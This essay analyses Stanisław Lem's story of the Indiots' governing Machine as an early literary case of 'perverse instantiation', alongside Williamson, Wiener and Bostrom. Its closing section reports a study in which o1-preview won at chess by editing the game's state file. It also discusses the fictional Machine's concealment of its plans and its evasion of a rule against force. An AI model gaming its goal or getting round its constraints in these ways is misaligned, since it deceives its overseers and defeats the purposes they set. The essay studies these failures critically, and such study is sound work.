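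The preface to the voyages names some of Lem's models by ranking Tichy with Baron Münchhausen, Swift's Gulliver, Maître Alcofribas (a pen name of Rabelais) and one Pavel Masloboynikov. Scholars had overlooked the last name until a reader on an internet forum identified it, and Wołk followed the clue. Masloboynikov is a fictional chronicler in *The History of a Town*, an 1870 satire by the Russian writer Mikhail Saltykov-Shchedrin, whose character names Lem also imitated in *Korzenie*. In the novel, a series of dreadful governors rules a town called Głupów in Polish, from the word for "stupid". One governor has a musical mechanism in place of a brain but still collects overdue taxes. Another knocks the town down and builds a new one somewhere else.

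Communist officials approved of the novel as an attack on the tsars. Wołk thinks Lem named Masloboynikov as a hint that readers could look for political allusions in the voyages too. Wołk doesn't connect the mechanical governor with the Machine, but it is striking that both works portray a people named for their stupidity and ruled by a mechanism. Wołk traces the preface containing the hint no further back than the book *Sezam*, so people who read the story in the magazine probably never saw it.

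Lem took the voyage to an invented nation with familiar vices from Swift. His debt to Voltaire is clearest in Tichy's conversation on the palace steps. Candide's misfortunes refute the doctrine that this is the best of all possible worlds, but his tutor keeps asserting it even after ceasing to believe it. Similarly, Tichy's informant has watched almost everyone he knew disappear, yet still insists that there can be no injustice where the law proclaims freedom.

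Lem returned to uniformity in the Thirteenth Voyage, first printed in September 1956, when the thaw was well under way. Tichy visits two neighbouring planets, Pinta and Panta. On Pinta, the authorities insist that people should live like fish, and officially nobody gets wet in water. Anyone suspected of disloyalty is sentenced to "free sculpting", and Tichy comes under suspicion for owning a tin of sprats. On Panta, the inhabitants are biologically identical and take turns at each social role, including that of father. No one seems to die, because there is always somebody to fill each role. When a woman gave birth while serving as a father, the Pantans passed a law that fathers could bear children.

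Wołk thinks Pinta closely resembles life under communism but Panta resembles the Western democracies only vaguely, so it is too simple to read the two planets as the Soviet bloc and the West. He sees Panta as fulfilling a wish to escape freedom, risk and responsibility. The Indiots' council has the same wish when it hands over the power it has grown too tired to use. The Pantans, unlike the discs, are alive and appear to have accepted their condition willingly. By 1956 Lem could satirise a communist police state fairly openly, and he did so with Pinta. He still gave uniformity a separate planet, which suggests that it interested him for its own sake and not just as a code for Stalinism.

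### Was Lem also warning about machines?

In all these readings the Machine is a metaphor, whether for a state, an ideology or an overconfident intellect. Jarzębski finds a similar figure in *The Cyberiad*, Lem's later book of fables about robot engineers, whom he regards as parodies of politicians. The engineers try to create a happy society from a simple recipe, such as making everyone love one another, without working out what it will lead to. He says a politician may also end up watching in horror as the mechanism he designed escapes his control and works against its purpose. This description, in which the machine is a metaphor for government, fits the Indiots' council very well.

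But Lem was also interested in actual machines when he wrote the story. Stalinist propaganda condemned cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, as a reactionary pseudo-science. Gajewska shows that Lem cautiously defended it in "Sezam", where a professor explains how a giant computer works and why it can't answer questions that science hasn't yet answered. Budrowska quotes an account in which a publisher's reviewer accused Lem of smuggling cybernetics into *The Magellanic Cloud* under the invented name "mechaneuristics".

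The computer in "Sezam" is harmless, but the loyalty machine in "Electronic Subversive Ideas Detector" locks up the professor who promoted it, much as the Machine turns its constructor into a disc. Gajewska observes that the loyalty machine story assumes cybernetics could serve social engineering, an idea with followers in both the United States and the Soviet Union. By 1954, Lem had published two stories in which a device for controlling people acts against the man responsible for it, so it is reasonable to think that the danger of such devices was part of his subject, although both stories also work as political satire.

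Lem took the idea further in his non-fiction. In *Dialogues* (1957), as Jarzębski explains, he treated society as a system whose parts exchange information, and which runs into serious trouble when something blocks that exchange. He addressed government by machine directly in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a long study of where technology might lead, in the sections called "The Black Box" and "The Dangers of Electrocracy". A black box is a device known only by its inputs and outputs. Lem considers having such a device regulate a society, and the danger is that the people who rely on it can't follow how it reaches its decisions or foresee their consequences.

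This clearly resembles the position of the constructor, who according to his son knew no more than the council about what his Machine would do. *Summa Technologiae* shows that Lem came to regard rule by machine as a practical problem as well as a figure of speech, but not that he already did so in 1953. He wrote it after a decade in which cybernetics had become respectable in the Soviet bloc and he had thought a great deal more about it, and a writer may well use a machine as an image of the state before taking an interest in the machine itself. The story also differs from the later argument in an important way, because the Machine's reasoning is not hidden. It explains clearly what it means by order as soon as the council asks, but by then millions of Indiots have gone into the Palace.

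## Whether the story shows perverse instantiation

The Machine's late explanation of "order" is also the best reason for calling the story a case of perverse instantiation. The label fits only if someone gives the machine a goal, the machine meets it as worded, the result defeats what they wanted, and the cause is the wording rather than a hostile or faulty machine.

### The goal, the result and the gap between them

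The story states the Machine's goal plainly. In *Diarios de las estrellas*, Jadwiga Maurizio's Spanish translation (Lem, 1979), the constructor asks what the Machine is for using the words *objetivo final*, or "final objective", which is very close to Bostrom's "final goal". The council answers that it is for perfect and absolute order. A machine may not have the goal its engineer was given, but the constructor's son insists that his father followed the instructions exactly, and everything the Machine says about its work is consistent with this.

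Whether the Machine meets that goal depends on what "order" means. The council was complaining about disobedience, so most listeners would have taken it to mean public order. The Machine takes it to mean regular arrangement, like tiles on a floor, and arguably ignores the rest of the sentence. But the discs satisfy the council's sense as well, since no citizens are left to riot or break the law. The reading guide *Superintelligence 12* describes perverse instantiation as a request that turns out to be "most satisfiable in unforeseen and destructive ways". That description fits the story well, because objects that can't move are much easier to keep in order than people.

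However, if the Machine finishes the job, it will break one of the council's requirements even as worded. A notable had asked for its actions to give people agreeable sensations. The food, the music and the Palace do so for the first fortnight, but once the last Indiot is a disc, nobody will be left to enjoy the patterns.

The definition also concerns only the wishes of the people who set the goal, which leaves out the labourers, who wanted food and had no say. The council wanted the labourers quiet and its own members safe, and for a while it gets both, so when the councillors learn about the discs, they decide that things are not so bad. Had the Machine stopped there, it would have done something they were ashamed to order but willing to live with. A surprising method isn't perverse in itself either, since people build clever machines partly to find methods they haven't thought of. The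 result becomes perverse in Bostrom's sense because the Machine means to carry on until it has transformed every Indiot, including the councillors, who show that they don't want this by running away.

The synopsis at Blackwell's calls the Machine "ruthless", which is fair if it means that the Machine has no pity. The Machine is rude and tells the councillors that their muddled thinking irritates it, but it never expresses a wish to hurt anyone and believes it is improving people. Nothing suggests a breakdown, since it does what it announces and pauses only to think up more designs. However, it lures people in with food and marching bands without mentioning what happens inside, and someone on the staircase finally screams. This looks like a trap, but Bostrom's hypothetical machine would also hide its plans to protect its goal, so concealment doesn't prove malice.

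The story therefore passes all four steps, although it passes the third only because the councillors are in danger too.

### Was the choice free?

A machine that exploits the wording of its goal might also exploit the wording of its restrictions, so the council's limit on the Machine's methods provides a second test. For the first fortnight, the Machine comes close to keeping the letter of the limit while breaking its spirit. It gives no orders and stops nobody from leaving. The Indiots don't know enough to choose freely, but no instruction required the Machine to inform them. The Machine departs from the wording only by offering a single building instead of a range of possibilities, and it could defend this only by counting staying outside as the other option.

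The black automata are harder to excuse. The planet's supreme law forbids force, and an automaton that takes a man to the Palace at his brother's request is still using force. The councillors had found that the Machine broke no law, but that was before it made this offer.

So the Machine breaks the limit in letter as well as in spirit. A strictly literal machine would have been stuck, because several thousand priests and notables were keeping away from the gates and it had no permitted way to get them inside. Lem's Machine gets round its own rule with an argument that only sounds legal. It behaves more like a crooked official than a literal-minded program, and at this point the story becomes mainly political satire.

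### Objections

The story can show perverse instantiation even if the Machine stands for a regime rather than an AI, because the definition concerns only how a goal, a result and somebody's wishes are related. Zebrowski (2021) argues in *Artificial instinct* that Lem's robot stories teach lessons about human and social failures rather than technological breakdowns. But even if the Machine is the Stalinist state, it still received a request for order and delivered discs. Reading it as a regime does defeat any claim that Lem was forecasting how AI would behave. Wołk compares the voyages to philosophical tales, which are free to ignore probability, and a satirist arranges events to suit the satire. The plot can therefore illustrate the problem but is no evidence that real machines will have it.

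Another objection is that the rulers are to blame, because they refused every reform that might have fed the labourers and then ordered a machine to save themselves from deciding. Much of the disaster is their fault, but the definition doesn't require the people who set the goal to be innocent. The objection does show that perverse instantiation leaves out the harm in the goal itself. Better wording would have saved the councillors, but a Machine that did exactly what they wanted would still have put down the revolt and left the labourers starving beside full warehouses.

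Indiots also send one another to the Palace, but millions had already walked in by themselves by that night, and the denunciations account for only a few thousand more. Those few thousand do include the councillors, whose wishes are the ones that count. But before the Machine offered them the automata, it had told them that it would not rest until its work was complete. Its plan was already contrary to their wishes, and their fear of one another only helped the Machine carry it out.

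The hardest case is Tichy's informant, who knows what the Palace does and strides in. If the people who set a goal come to accept the result, it is less clear that the machine has violated their intentions. One reply is that their intentions at the time are what count, and no councillor asked to become a disc. The victims of Bostrom's machine with the electrodes would presumably say they were happy, and he still counts that as a failure. The comparison isn't exact, because Lem's Machine never tampers with the informant's brain. But the informant never says that he looks forward to being a disc, and mostly defends the Machine's respect for the law. He comes closest in his last words. In the Spanish text, he says that nobody would prefer a limit on his liberty to a "glo...", apparently the start of "glorious", before the opening door cuts him off.

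### How early is it?

Lem's story appeared about sixty years before Bostrom's term, but the idea is older than both. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), an English family acquires a dried paw that grants wishes, and the father asks for two hundred pounds. The next day machinery at a factory kills his son, and the firm pays the family exactly that sum in compensation. The harm is deliberate, though, because a holy man put a spell on the paw to show that people who interfere with fate come to grief. Lem's Machine isn't trying to teach anyone a lesson, and it can give its own reasons for its actions.

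Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in July 1947, comes much closer. Robots called humanoids have orders to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They carry out these orders by forbidding anything risky, until people can do little but sit with folded hands, and they operate on the brains of those who remain unhappy. This is arguably a cleaner example than Lem's, because the inventor meant well and the robots work perfectly. But it lacks the rule about consent. The humanoids openly overrule people for their own good, while Lem's Machine has to get people to agree, or at least to appear to. Lem also shows the commission being drawn up, so readers can compare the order with the result.

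Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued the same point. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he warned that a decision-making machine that cannot learn will be completely literal-minded, and he illustrated the danger with Jacobs's story. He also discussed the French friar Dominique Dubarle, who in 1948 had imagined a *machine à gouverner* (governing machine). The council in the Spanish version of Lem's story orders a *Máquina de Gobernar*, which means the same thing. Lem was interested in cybernetics by then, but the resemblance is not enough to show that he got the idea from Wiener or Dubarle.

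Wiener stated the problem most clearly in a 1960 article for *Science*, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation". He wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Lem never puts it so exactly, but he gives a full case, which Wiener does not. In Lem's story, a committee writes a bad order, forgets to keep an off switch and then persuades itself to accept the result.

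It is therefore fair to call the 1953 story early, but not the first. Even among stories about machines, Williamson's came six years before it.

### Who has cited the story

Searches for "Phools" and "Indiots" found no alignment paper or forum post that uses the story as an example of perverse instantiation. The results for "Phools" are mostly booksellers and reviews, including one in Kirkus Reviews that calls the English volume "sharp satire". These searches could easily miss an author who retold the plot without naming the people. The Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety, has a post called *AI safety in the age of neural networks and Stanislaw Lem 1959 prediction*. Judging by its title, the post seems to be about a different text, from six years after the Indiots story.

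Philosophers who use Lem to discuss AI have chosen other stories. Krzanowski and Polak (2021), in *The Future of AI*, read five tales from *The Cyberiad* as warnings about technology. They connect one, "Trurl's Machine", with the paperclip scenario. In that tale a giant thinking machine insists that two and two make seven, and chases its builder across the country when he insults it. The tale of the Indiots would have suited their purpose better, because Trurl's machine first malfunctions and then turns vengeful, and perverse instantiation excludes both causes.

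Another of their five stories, "How the World Was Saved", depends more than any other by Lem on taking words literally. The engineer Trurl builds a machine that can make anything beginning with the letter n, and his rival Klapaucius orders it to do Nothing. In the extract on Lem.pl, the machine sits still, and Klapaucius complains that he had meant "dynamic, aggressive Nothingness". The machine then begins to delete the universe. As Krzanowski and Polak point out, when it stops it can restore only things that begin with n. The disaster comes from a word, but Klapaucius himself insists on the dangerous meaning, whereas the Indiots' council never suspects that "order" has a dangerous meaning.

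Krzanowski and Polak quote, in a footnote, a description of an AI that has a beneficial task but finds a destructive way to do it. This is perverse instantiation, though the description doesn't use the term, and they don't connect it with any of Lem's stories. They complain that this scenario distracts from the harm that social networks are already doing.

Zebrowski says serious AI ethicists almost never start from Lem's fiction. They usually start from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which the 2012 anthology *Robot Ethics* mentions thirteen times in nine chapters. Zebrowski doesn't mention the Indiots, and might not welcome their use as a warning about superintelligence. *Artificial instinct* describes such fears as unfounded and Lem's robot fiction as "one giant mockery" of the whole idea.

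*Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* (Brown, 2026) relies on *Summa Technologiae* and *Golem XIV*, a book about a military supercomputer. Golem's makers try to instil American political principles and obedience to the president in it, but it announces that it has no interest in the country's supremacy. The Indiots' Machine does nearly the opposite, as it accepts its goal and refuses to give it up. *Ijon Tichy meets artificial Intelligence* uses Tichy's Twenty-First Voyage, with its rubbish in orbit, rather than the one about the Indiots.

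Journalists apply Bostrom's term to fiction. Popular Science, for example, used it for Ultron, the film robot who wants to save the world by wiping out humanity. Anyone who reads Wikiwand's plot summary of the Indiots story could easily make the same connection. The summary's mistake about unemployment makes the example neater than Lem's own, because turning the Indiots into discs would end unemployment.

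### Cheating at chess

Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, described a much smaller, real case from 2025 in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*. They told language models to win against a powerful chess engine and let them type commands on the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, tried to hack the game in 45 of 122 attempts and won that way seven times. In one run it wrote that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then altered the file that recorded the position of the pieces, and the engine resigned. Two models without that training, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried such tricks only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. The problem persisted in the 2026 tests with the empty file.

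The Indiots' story fits this case in several ways. The researchers stated a goal, and the computer recorded a win that nobody who wants to see a game of chess would accept. They did not specify "fairly", much as the council did not specify "alive". The program showed no sign of malice and had not broken down.

But o1-preview won by breaking the rules of chess, whereas the Machine claims to the end that it is keeping the law. The model had one game to win rather than a permanent goal, and in most games it didn't try to cheat. The researchers were testing whether it would, so the result didn't defeat their hopes, and they could start another game at any time. They could also read the model's reasoning in its log, but the Indiots' council had no way to read the Machine's.
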